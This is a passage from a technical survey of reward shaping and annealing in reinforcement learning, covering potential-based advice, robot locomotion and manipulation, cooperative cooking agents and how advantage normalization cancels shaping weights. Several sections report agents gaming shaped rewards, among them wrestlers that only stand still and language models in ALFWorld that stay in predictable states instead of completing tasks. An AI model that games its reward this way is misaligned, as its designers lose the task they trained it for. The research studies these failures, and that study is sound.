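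Even this kind of annealing can briefly disturb learning. If a Q-learning table has converged in a deterministic task and the designer then cuts the shaping weight by d, the correction to an action's value when the agent next tries it is proportional to −dF. Actions that raise the potential therefore lose value at first, until the rest of the table adjusts. Smaller cuts disturb the values less, but a tabular learner gains nothing from them because its best policy was already correct.

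### Turning any advice into a potential

People often find it easier to give advice about actions, such as "move right or down", than to score states. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extends potentials to state-action pairs. The shaping then lowers each action's value by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

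Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) claimed in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that any reward function could be turned into such a potential with the same guarantee. Their method learns Φ during training as a second value function whose reward is the negative of the advice reward. Once Φ converges, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice reward on average. They argued that the agent had nothing to add back because Φ started at zero.

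Behboudian and colleagues found an error in this argument. The agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one. Without that correction, an agent whose potential has settled learns from the true reward plus the advice, which is ordinary shaping and isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

They demonstrated the problem on a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that rewarded moves away from it. Averaged over 50 runs, the original method failed to find the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected method found it. When the advice was good, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice made the learned potential more and more negative, so the amount the agent added back was lower than the amount used in earlier updates, which discouraged the advised moves.

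Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the true reward alone and learns Φ from the advice separately. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the minus sign is there because Φ accumulates the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, reaching zero after C episodes. This is annealing applied to the choice of actions instead of the reward. When ξ reaches zero, the values in Q contain no advice reward that the agent would have to unlearn, although the advice has influenced which states the agent visited.

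| Task | Advised action | Best C | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 grid | Move toward the goal | 50 | 50 |
| 2-by-2 grid | Move away from the goal | 5 | 50 |
| 20-by-20 grid | Move right or down, toward the goal | 100 | 50 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Push the way the pole leans | 200 | 30 |

PIES found the best policy on the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent in all three tasks, though only slightly faster on the small grid, which was already easy. It also beat the corrected version of the earlier method in the two larger tasks.

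The table also shows that Behboudian and colleagues chose C according to the quality of the advice, using a fast decay for bad advice and a slow one for good advice. This weakens the evidence, because a designer who knew the advice was bad would not use it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes the fixed schedule because it can waste samples on bad advice and drop good advice too soon, and proposes adjusting the influence of the advice during training.

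### Why designers still anneal

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues at MIT tested potentials on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. They note that most successful robot learning uses direct rewards for being in a desirable state, such as having an upright torso. Any such reward can serve as a potential, but the agent is then rewarded for improving its posture, not for holding it.

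The researchers trained ten robots with each kind of shaping and ten with none. Potentials sped up learning only marginally. Their main advantage was easier tuning. When the researchers varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their chosen values, performance changed much less with potentials than with direct rewards. Large direct rewards made the robots sacrifice running performance for posture, especially when the reward was for keeping the torso upright.

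Potentials also affect the behavior that robots learn. With a target height of 0.60 meters, the directly rewarded robots ran at an average height of 0.596 meters, while the robots with potentials averaged 0.639 meters. This departure is appropriate if the target was only a guess about what helps running, but a height the designer wants for its own sake belongs in the true reward.

Jeon and colleagues also gave up the exact guarantee. They found that training was unstable with the correct shaping formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so they used F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and kept the agent's γ at 0.99. With the correct formula, moving from a potential of 0.995 to 1 gives 0.99 − 0.995 = −0.005, which penalizes progress. Their version adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct shaping, so the agent also receives 1% of the new state's potential as a direct reward. Annealing the shaping to zero would remove this extra reward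 too.

Other standard parts of a training system can break the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines whether the guarantees still hold with replay buffers, which store past steps for reuse, and reward normalization, which rescales rewards during training. If a buffer stores shaped rewards computed from an old potential Φ, the agent may add one version of Φ and subtract another. A rescaling factor that changes during an episode leaves the same kind of uncancelled term as a changing shaping weight. *Reward-Zero* (2026) notes that many learned exploration bonuses also violate the theorem's assumptions, because they change during training or depend on learned representations.

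*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to produce a potential and improve it during training, so the designer doesn't have to write one by hand. The method relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to justify changing the potential and on Grześ's rule for final states. A poor potential can still slow learning.

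Neither potentials nor annealing can correct a true reward that leaves out something the designer wants. *medR* (2026) argues that in medical treatment, leaving the best policy unchanged is useful only if the original reward, which is based on mortality, already describes ideal care. Similarly, if a robot's true reward is only for reaching a goal, the designer may also want a permanent penalty on violent movements. Annealing would remove that penalty, and turning it into a potential would stop it from affecting which policy is best.

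## How robots and simulated athletes have been trained this way

Most robots and simulated athletes learn from direct rewards for speed, posture or distance to a target, so their designers must decide whether and when to remove these rewards. The best-known cases date from 2017 to 2022. Some include a learner that kept its shaped reward throughout, which gives the clearest evidence of what removal achieves.

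### Contact sports in simulation

The penalty shootout that Bansal and colleagues used in 2017 was one of four simulated games. In the other three, two agents raced toward opposite goals, one agent tried to stop another from getting past, or two agents wrestled in a round sumo ring. Some agents had a four-legged body with eight powered joints, and others had a humanoid body with 17. An agent gained 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing, and both wrestlers lost 1,000 for a draw in sumo.

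Bansal and colleagues adapted the dense reward from earlier work on walking and did not tune its weights. A humanoid wrestler gained 5 points for each step its body was high enough off the ground and lost 5 for each step it was not. It also lost points for being away from the center of the ring, for effort and for hard impacts. The kicker in the shootout gained reward for moving forward and lost some when it was far from the ball or the ball was far from the goal. Some agents later learned to tackle, duck or feint, although no term rewarded these moves.

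The weight α on the dense reward reached zero after 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in the shootout. Each round used 409,600 steps of experience, so the dense reward in sumo lasted for about 205 million steps. Agents typically spent only 10% to 15% of their training with the dense reward. The final reward in the shootout also gave a successful defender an extra 500 for having touched the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because these bonuses made its defending look more realistic.

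To see what annealing contributed, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of the dense and competitive rewards throughout training. They matched these agents against annealed ones in sumo and in the shootout, with 800 games at each of several points in training. The annealed agents won by a clear margin, both as kickers and as defenders. The agents that kept the dense reward also needed more experience to learn. In sumo, they only stood and moved toward the center of the ring. In the shootout, the defenders stayed upright without learning to defend, and the kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, so an annealed defender could easily stop them.

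The sizes of the rewards help explain the passive wrestlers. The discount factor was 0.995, so a humanoid that stands forever collects 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000 points, as much as an immediate win. If it stands for T steps and then wins, it receives

1,000 × (1 − 0.995ᵀ) + 1,000 × 0.995ᵀ = 1,000,

whatever T is. Leaving aside the other terms, a wrestler that kept the standing bonus gained nothing by winning sooner. Even a draw after 500 steps would have been worth about 837. Under the competitive reward alone, a win is worth 606 after 100 steps and 367 after 200, and a draw after 500 steps is worth −82.

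The experiment shows that keeping the dense reward did harm, but not whether a wrestler that had already settled into standing still would start to fight once the standing bonus ended. The annealed agents lost the bonus gradually and early, perhaps before such a habit could form.

At least one skill that the dense reward encouraged did last. Bansal and colleagues exposed an agent trained in sumo to simulated wind, which it had never encountered. In the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind the figures were 123 and 95. A sumo wrestler that falls loses the match, so the competitive reward probably maintained and improved the agent's balance after the standing bonus had gone.

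*CompetEvo* reused the sumo game in 2024. Its dense reward still favored staying near the center, but it also rewarded moving toward the opponent and pushing it out quickly, which are closer to what wins a match.

### Legged robots that have to reach a target

Designers commonly reward walking robots for matching a commanded speed at every time step. This dense reward discourages a robot from slowing down before a risky foothold or speeding up to jump a gap. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) instead gave ANYmal, a four-legged robot, six seconds to reach a target between 1 and 5 meters away. The robot received its task reward only during the last second, in proportion to 1/(1 + d²), where d is its distance from the target in meters. It was free to choose its route and gait.

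Because this reward comes so late, Rudin and colleagues added a shaped reward for moving toward the target. It equals the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction to the target, so the robot gets 1 for moving straight toward the target, 0 for moving sideways and −1 for moving directly away, regardless of its speed.

The researchers removed the direction reward automatically once the task reward reached half of its maximum. A robot earns that much by spending the last second one meter from the target. A robot that never moved would average only about 15% of the maximum, so the robots had to make real progress before losing the direction reward. Keeping it would have penalized robots for walking around high obstacles, which can require moving away from the target for a while.

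A second addition to the reward stayed throughout training. The robots were penalized for torque and abrupt actions, and discounting makes later penalties count for less, so they learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. To prevent this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted 1 whenever a robot was moving slower than 0.1 meters per second while more than half a meter from the target. Removing this penalty would bring the problem back, because the discounting continues throughout training.

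The table compares their robots with two alternatives. It gives the hardest version of each terrain on which a robot succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Terrain | Reward for matching a commanded speed | Reward for being near the target, at every step | Reward for being near the target, in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
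| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

Robots with the late reward did best on every terrain, although their training was less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail. The comparison supports using a sparse final reward, but it is weaker evidence about the direction reward, because Rudin and colleagues did not report results for robots that kept the direction reward throughout training or never had it.

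Each of their robots picked up a lasting habit of walking in only one direction relative to its body, turning around instead of walking backward or sideways. The direction varied from one training run to the next. The shaped reward is not an obvious cause, since it depends on where the robot is going and not on which way it faces. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) solved the problem by adding mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data.

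That paper trained separate policies for walking, jumping, crouching, and climbing up and down. Its list of rewards includes the direction reward, with a weight of 1 and no rule for removing it. A separate network guided the robot through whole obstacle courses and was penalized for the robot's distance from the goal only at the last step. To help this network learn, the designers first put the goals close to the robot and moved them farther away as it improved, instead of adding a shaped reward.

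In more recent work on the same robot, *Parkour in the Wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) dropped the direction reward for a later stage of training. They first trained nine expert policies, each on its own terrain, and then trained a single network to imitate them all. They refined this network by reinforcement learning on the nine original terrains and 15 scans of real rubble. The rewards for the refinement include a penalty for waiting but no direction term, presumably because the network could already walk to a target.

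Other recent designs still reward movement toward the goal. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) trains legged robots to explore mazes. When a robot has a commanded destination, it earns reward for moving toward that destination and for arriving, and loses reward for stalling.

Some robots cannot use a target reward. The robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) doesn't track its own position, so it has to follow speed commands. With the usual reward for matching the command, it moved too cautiously to cross obstacles. The formula in *Echo in the Steps* (2026), a paper on humanoid parkour, suggests why. A robot told to walk at 0.5 meters per second can stand still and receive e⁻¹, or 37%, of the maximum reward for matching its speed, which is 0.74 per step at that reward's weight of 2. A "Don't Wait" penalty of 1.5 more than cancels this. Following the command is the task itself here, so the designer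 would have no reason to anneal the speed reward.

### Robot arms with inaccurate rewards

A dense reward can also mislead a robot when the designer cannot measure progress accurately. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, studied a simulated arm with seven joints that had to touch or lift a 5-centimeter block. A neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 centimeters.

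In the touching task, the dense reward at each step was 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in meters from the gripper to the block's estimated position. It rose from almost 0 at long distances to 1 within 3 centimeters. The sparse reward was 1 if the gripper touched the block and 0 otherwise, so it did not depend on the camera.

Suppose the camera places the block 5 centimeters from its true position. A gripper at the false position earns 1 per step, while one at the center of the real block earns 1 − tanh(0.5), or about 0.54, so the dense reward trains the arm to miss. An error of 1.4 centimeters matters much less because it is within the 3-centimeter tolerance.

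Luo and colleagues used the dense reward for a preset number of episodes and then switched completely to the sparse one, a method they called Dense2Sparse. With the camera correctly aligned, arms trained with Dense2Sparse or with the dense reward alone succeeded at the touching task every time, and arms trained on the sparse reward alone succeeded 95% of the time.

The differences grew when Luo and colleagues moved the camera out of alignment. With a shift of 10 degrees, the success rate with the sparse reward alone fell to 33%, but with Dense2Sparse it stayed at about 100%. They also scored each arm by the dense reward it would have earned with exact position measurements, out of a possible 200 per episode. The Dense2Sparse arms scored about 175, the dense-reward arms about 105 and the sparse-reward arms about 55.

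Lifting the block was harder even with an aligned camera. Dense2Sparse succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 65% for the dense reward alone and 60% for the sparse reward alone. An arm whose dense reward used the block's exact position did about as well as Dense2Sparse, so switching to the sparse reward made up for almost all of the harm from the inaccurate dense reward. The "sparse" reward for lifting still included smaller rewards for touching and grasping the block, so the arm never had to learn from lifting alone.

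The differences are large, but they come from three random seeds per method, and Luo and colleagues did not test a physical robot. The error they studied was also easy to correct. An arm that reaches slightly to one side of a block will sometimes touch it by accident, and training on the sparse reward can then improve its aim. An exploit that keeps the robot far from success would be harder to correct, because the robot would earn the sparse reward much less often.

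The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tapering off a distance reward as the policy learns the final objective. It warns that abrupt or unmonitored changes can give the critic a moving target, encourage the policy to exploit loopholes, or leave it suited to an intermediate objective. It also recommends checking performance on the final task throughout training, since a smooth learning curve can hide these problems.

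The manipulation system by Zhang and colleagues starts with a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, then linearly reduces the weight of its progress reward. They argue that progress rewards help most while success is rare, but may later dilute the signal from completing the whole task and steer the robot toward local gains.

Their results provide little support for the annealing itself. On ten long simulated tasks, a robot with a constant progress reward succeeded 89.0% of the time and one with an annealed reward 89.6%. With 50 trials per task, the gap is three successes out of 500, which could easily be chance. All three robots tested used the same new method for assigning credit to earlier actions, which raised the success rate from 78.2% to 87.8% without any progress reward.

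### Demonstrations that fade out

Designers can also guide a robot by showing it what to do. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, open a door, hammer a nail and turn a pen. They collected 25 demonstrations of each task. For most tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove gave the demonstrations in virtual reality. The pen task was too difficult to demonstrate without a sense of touch, so they took those demonstrations from a program that had trained for a long time on a carefully shaped reward.

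The hand first learned to copy the demonstrations, which was usually not enough to succeed. It then learned from a sparse reward for completing the task, but each update also made the demonstrated actions more probable. The weight on this demonstration term was

w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × A,

where k counts the updates so far and A is the largest advantage in the hand's recent experience, meaning how much better an action did than expected. The factor 0.95ᵏ halves about every 14 updates. Rajeswaran and colleagues reasoned that the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the hand's own at first, but that they would bias learning once the hand became about as good as the demonstrator. This is the same reason that designers give for annealing a shaped reward.

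Like a shaped reward, the demonstration term guides the hand before it has succeeded and distorts the final policy if its weight stays high. But the term is part of the update, not the reward, so the hand can't accumulate more of it by repeating a movement, as the agent in the earlier loop example does with shaped reward. The critic's value estimates also don't include the term, so they don't have to adjust to lost reward when it fades. The main danger is that the hand will copy the demonstrator's mistakes.

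The table shows how many hours of simulated experience the hand needed to reach a 90% success rate.

| Task | Sparse reward with demonstrations | Shaped reward only | Sparse reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | Never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The 3.3 hours for the pen does not include the time spent training the program that gave the demonstrations. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of fading the demonstration term, because Rajeswaran and colleagues did not report a version with a constant weight. They did find that performance was not very sensitive to the two constants in the formula.

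Hands trained on shaped rewards often moved strangely, for example by gripping the hammer awkwardly or using the wrist to unlatch the door. In the ball task, they coped poorly when the ball's size or mass changed. These hands kept their shaped reward throughout training, so their odd movements may have been a response to it rather than a leftover from earlier training. Hands trained with demonstrations moved more naturally and coped better with changes to the ball.

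*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the same method to physical robot hands. It notes that the policies trained in the earlier simulations outperformed the demonstrations but kept their style. By the time the simulated hands reached 90% success, the factor 0.95ᵏ had fallen to between 6% and 21% of its starting value, depending on the task, so the style remained after most of the direct pressure to imitate was gone. This would be expected if a human-like movement completes the task as well as any other, because the sparse reward would then not favor a different movement.

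*Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) later used the method with a demonstration weight that decays to zero. Some more recent systems keep imitation in the reward permanently, as *EaDex*, discussed earlier, does with its lower bounds. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) rewards robots for following predictions of how a person would move, and adds a sparse task reward multiplied by a constant. Its robots performed about as well as robots trained with a handwritten dense reward, while robots trained with only the sparse reward failed to learn.

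Legged robots can also benefit from recorded movement. In *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026), a humanoid trained with shaped rewards alone, without human reference motions, got over a 36-centimeter obstacle but failed on higher ones. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) notes that rewards for reaching a position generally need extensive shaping to produce smooth motion, and uses recorded animal movements to give a four-legged robot a natural gait. A reward for natural movement should be kept if the designer wants that movement for its own sake.

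A dense reward may also be safe to keep because of its form. *DreamControl* (2025) trains humanoids on tasks such as picking up objects and pressing buttons. In one comparison method, the dense reward at each step is the decrease in distance between a body part and its target. This is the undiscounted form of potential that Jeon and colleagues used for their running humanoid. Without discounting, a robot gains nothing by moving back and forth.

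### Cooking together

Annealing is also common in research on cooperation, where a popular test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to study how well agents work with people after training. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and nothing else counts toward their score.

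During training, Carroll and colleagues also rewarded the cooks for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking, and picking up the soup with a dish. They reduced these rewards linearly to zero. When an agent practiced with a copy of itself, the rewards reached zero after 2.5 million steps in four of the five kitchens and after 3.5 million in the fifth.

Carroll and colleagues also trained small populations of agents that practiced with one another. The shaping lasted between 3 and 7 million steps, out of 5 to 11 million steps of training per agent. If both figures count steps in the same way, the shaping took up between 38% and 88% of training, depending on the kitchen, compared with 10% to 15% in the contact sports. They did not compare these agents with ones that kept the shaped rewards, so their results don't show whether the longer schedule left any unwanted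 habits.

Carroll and colleagues ran into a problem that removing the shaped reward could not solve. When they trained an agent with a competent model of a human player, the agent often let its partner do the cooking and never learned to play well. Both cooks share the points for a delivery, so the idle agent still earned the true reward. In most kitchens, they therefore started the agent with a copy of itself as its partner and gradually replaced the copy with the human model. This changed the agent's environment and was separate from annealing its reward. One kitchen did not need this change because neither cook could deliver a soup alone.

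Researchers still use shaped rewards for this game. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) gives 3 points for each step such as putting an onion in the pot, and 20 for delivering a soup. Three onions thus earn 9 points, nearly half the reward for a delivery.

*CooT* (2025) gives the usual reason for annealing these dense rewards, which is that they are unavailable when the agents are tested, so relying on them creates a mismatch between training and use. A trained policy doesn't need rewards to act, but the mismatch matters because the agent has learned to maximize a score that includes onions and dishes, while the test counts only deliveries. To measure how much the performance of two earlier methods depends on the dense reward, *CooT* also includes versions of them that learn from deliveries alone.

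*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains agents under ten sets of shaped rewards, with weights between 0 and 10 on each term, to produce partners that play in different ways. The aim is to prepare agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. A lasting influence on how the agents play is useful here, whereas a designer who anneals a shaped reward usually wants to keep only the skills it taught.

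## Choosing when and how fast to remove the shaping

A designer rarely knows in advance when an agent will be able to find the true reward without shaping. The simplest schedules depend only on elapsed time, while others respond to the agent's progress or adjust the shaping weight automatically.

### Fixed schedules

Linear decay lowers λ by the same amount at every step. Exponential decay multiplies it by the same factor at every step, so λ = e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ is the time λ takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. Single-step decay keeps λ constant and then sets it to zero.

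In the earlier choice between a loop and a goal, the goal becomes better once λ falls below about 0.09. Linear decay from 1 reaches this threshold after 91% of the schedule, and exponential decay after about 2.4 time constants. The table shows when three example schedules reach different weights.

| Shaping weight | Linear over 1,000,000 steps | Exponential with τ = 200,000 steps | Single step at 500,000 |
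|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 139,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.09 | 910,000 | 482,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 990,000 | 921,000 | 500,000 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | Never | 500,000 |

With the linear schedule, looping remains the best policy for 910,000 steps. If training ends when the schedule does, the agent has only 90,000 steps to learn a different policy. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by ending their linear schedule early in training.

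Exponential decay takes the same time for every tenfold reduction, about 461,000 steps in this example. Linear decay takes 90,000 steps to go from 0.1 to 0.01 and only 9,000 to go from 0.01 to 0.001. Exponential decay therefore gives the agent more time to adjust when the threshold is very low. But it never reaches zero, so the designer has to cut off the remainder at some point.

There is little direct evidence on whether gradual changes work better than abrupt ones. *ToolRL* (2025) compared them while training language models to use software tools, using a reward that gave partial credit for the right tool, parameter names and parameter values. Changing the reward scales in two stages lowered performance, while adjusting them continuously could improve it, so *ToolRL* recommends gradual changes. However, Luo and colleagues' robot arms did well after an abrupt switch from a dense reward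 to a sparse one. An abrupt switch is probably safer when the agent already succeeds often enough to learn from the sparse reward.

A designer can also make the reward stricter instead of changing its weight. *MATCH* (2026) describes an earlier method, Tool-Zero, that becomes stricter in stages about partly correct tool calls.

### Removing the shaping too early or too late

Suppose shaping has taught the agent to make each choice correctly with probability p in the earlier task, which requires ten correct choices in a row. The agent completes the task with probability p¹⁰, which is 1 in 1,024 at p = 0.5 and about 11% at p = 0.8. If it learns from batches of 32 episodes, a batch contains at least one success with probability 3% at p = 0.5 and 97% at p = 0.8. An agent that loses its shaping at p = 0.5 therefore gets no useful signal from most batches, even though it is already about a thousand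 times as likely to succeed as an agent that acts at random.

This suggests a minimum success rate to reach before removing the shaping. For a batch of n episodes to contain at least one success 95% of the time, the agent has to succeed in about 3/n of its episodes, or 9% for a batch of 32.

If the shaping is removed too late, its progress rewards can hold back an agent that already succeeds sometimes, even when the agent finds no way to exploit them. When Zhang and colleagues tested robots that had started from fewer demonstrations, rewards for completing subtasks led to higher success rates than denser rewards for progress within them, at least with the team's own learning method.

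A trigger removes the shaping when the agent reaches some level of performance. Rudin and colleagues, for example, required half of the maximum task reward. *EaDex* reduces the shaping in smaller steps, multiplying its imitation weights by a constant factor below 1 whenever the reward for making contact with objects and the average episode length both exceed set thresholds. It waits for a minimum time before the first reduction and between later ones to give the robot hand time to adapt. With a factor of 0.9, a weight of 1 would fall below 0.09 after 23 reductions.

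A trigger based on success fails in the loop example because the agent never reaches the goal, so the trigger never fires and λ stays at 1. A trigger based on shaped reward can fire too early, because a looping agent earns plenty of shaped reward without learning to reach the goal. *EaDex* runs some risk of this, since a hand can touch an object without completing the task. A designer can add a deadline that ends the shaping even if the trigger hasn't fired, but this doesn't teach the agent any skills it lacks.

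### When normalization cancels the shaping weight

Lowering λ may have no effect if the learner rescales its advantages, which measure how much better an action or attempt did than expected. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) lists advantage normalization among the design choices found in most implementations of PPO, a policy-gradient method used in many robot experiments. GRPO, a related method for training language models, makes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

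Suppose every attempt in the group fails, so all of them have the same true return C. If attempt i has a shaped return of sᵢ, its total return is C + λsᵢ and its advantage is

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄)/(λσ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄)/σ,

where s̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the shaped returns, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight λ cancels. Four failed attempts with shaped returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. At λ = 0, all four advantages are zero.

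In such groups, a gradual schedule therefore acts like a single step. The shaping keeps its full effect until λ reaches zero, and then the agent has nothing to learn from. Exponential decay makes this worse. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 1, the shaping still has half its effect after about 14 time constants.

This changes if, for example, the attempt with a shaped return of 0 succeeds and earns a true reward of 1. At λ = 0.01, its advantage is 1.73, while the other three get −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55. The differences due to shaping are now small, and they shrink as λ falls.

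The cancellation depends on several conditions:

- The true reward is the same for every attempt in the group. This can also happen when all of them succeed. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the cancellation for groups with equal task rewards and notes that it generally fails when those rewards vary.
- The shaped returns differ between attempts.
- The learner adds the two rewards together before normalizing, and divides by the standard deviation of that same group. Dividing by a fixed number would leave λ intact.
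- The spread due to shaping, λσ, is much larger than ε and the spread due to any other reward, such as a penalty for invalid actions.

PPO usually normalizes advantages over a large batch from many episodes, so λ cancels exactly only if none of them succeeds. But one success may not be enough to restore the effect of λ. Suppose that in a batch of 10,000 steps, a success adds 1 to the advantage of a single step, while the shaping produces advantages with a standard deviation of λ. The overall standard deviation is then about √(λ² + 1/10,000). Normalization divides by this value, so the shaping keeps 99.5% of its full strength at λ = 0.1, 71% at λ = 0.01, and 10% at λ = 0.001.

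PPO also computes advantages using the critic's estimates. If the critic's errors do not shrink along with λ, they eventually outweigh the shaping, and normalization then amplifies the errors instead of the shaping.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates the problem with language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. Each model also predicted its next observation, and its shaping reward was λ times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. At λ = 0.1, shaping could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total reward.

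Despite this small maximum, every ALFWorld run that kept the prediction reward and the standard normalization collapsed. The models learned to stay in predictable situations, where they made perfect predictions and never completed a task. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 with the 4-billion-parameter model. In all three runs, the largest advantage was between 7 and 9, with no trend across the weights, and the final success rate was at most 1%.

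When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation but kept the prediction reward, the success rate rose to 51.6%. Without the prediction reward, it was 49.5% with the division and 52.6% without it. The division was therefore necessary for the collapse, but the prediction reward didn't improve the success rate even without the division.

Annealing prevented the collapse only when it finished early. With a slow schedule, performance began its final decline when λ had fallen to 0.068, and the model did not recover during about 30 training steps with almost no shaping. A faster schedule, which ended while the model was still improving, reached a 40.1% success rate. These results come mostly from single runs, so the difference between 40.1% and 49.5% is less certain than the difference between either figure and a total collapse.

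One remedy is to normalize the true and shaped rewards separately and apply the weight afterward. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) recommends this for an adaptive penalty in language-model training. Separate normalization also prevented the collapse in Wang's experiments, but the success rate was only 31.2%. Ignoring groups in which every attempt failed instead gave a success rate of 39.6%. Centering the advantages without dividing them worked better than both of these methods.

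*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also normalizes the two rewards separately. It then combines them so that the auxiliary reward cannot raise a response that the main reward disfavors above one that the main reward favors. This rule does not constrain the auxiliary reward when every attempt fails, because the main reward then favors none of them.

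### Learning the weight from the true reward

Instead of choosing a schedule, a designer can treat the shaping weight as something to learn. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, used bi-level optimization, which places one optimization problem inside another. The agent receives

r + z(s, a) × f(s, a),

where r is the true reward, f is the shaped reward and z is a learned weight that can differ for every state and action. The inner problem is to find the policy that earns the most of this combined reward. The outer problem is to choose z so that the resulting policy earns the most true reward.

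The method alternates between updating the policy with the combined reward and adjusting z. To adjust z, it estimates how a small change in z would alter the policy, then moves z in the direction that increases the true return. The effect of z on the policy is hard to calculate exactly, so Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the policy z as an extra input, so that its actions depend directly on z. The second calculates how z affected the most recent policy update, and the third also tracks its effects through earlier updates.

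These methods were tested on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and the shaped reward was 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. With discrete actions, PPO without shaping kept the pole up for about 170 steps, while the methods with shaping came close to 200. With continuous force, two of the learned weights rose from 1, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8. The shaped reward was useful, so the method increased its weight instead of annealing it.

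Hu and colleagues then made the shaped reward harmful by giving the agent −0.1 for the same helpful pushes. Agents that received this reward at full weight performed poorly throughout. The bi-level methods learned negative weights, which turned the penalty back into a bonus, whereas a decay schedule can only remove a harmful reward. With continuous forces, two of the bi-level methods reached about 180 steps and the third reached 130.

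A single learned weight worked better and faster than a separate weight for each state when the shaping was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. When the shaping helped if the pole leaned right and hurt if it leaned left, the separate weights did better. Separate weights are therefore useful mainly when the quality of the shaping varies between states.

However, dropping a pole is easy, so the agent in these tests encountered the true reward from the start. In the loop example, an agent that never reaches the goal has a true return of zero, and a small change in z leaves it at zero, so the outer problem gives no direction for improving z.

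Population-based tuning adjusts the reward weights without calculating how they affect the policy. The designer trains many agents with different reward weights, copies the most successful ones and slightly changes the copies' reward weights. Hu and colleagues describe a related system from 2019 that learned rewards for important events in a capture-the-flag video game and reached human-level performance. The method suits competitive games because one side usually wins, so the designer can rank the agents even when they are all beginners. But if no agent can complete the task, the designer cannot rank them, and training a population takes far more computation than training one agent.

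Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey compares 12 families of methods for changing rewards during training, including fixed schedules and bi-level optimization. The relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stably the agent learns is an unresolved problem, according to the survey.

### Requiring good performance on the true task

Another approach is to keep the shaped reward only as long as it does not reduce performance on the true task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed a method called EIPO for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. With the bonus as the shaped reward, EIPO looks for the policy that maximizes

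J_R(π) + J_F(π), subject to J_R(π) = the best possible true return.

The best possible true return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the true reward alone and uses that policy's return instead. A number μ controls how strongly the method enforces the constraint. The main policy receives

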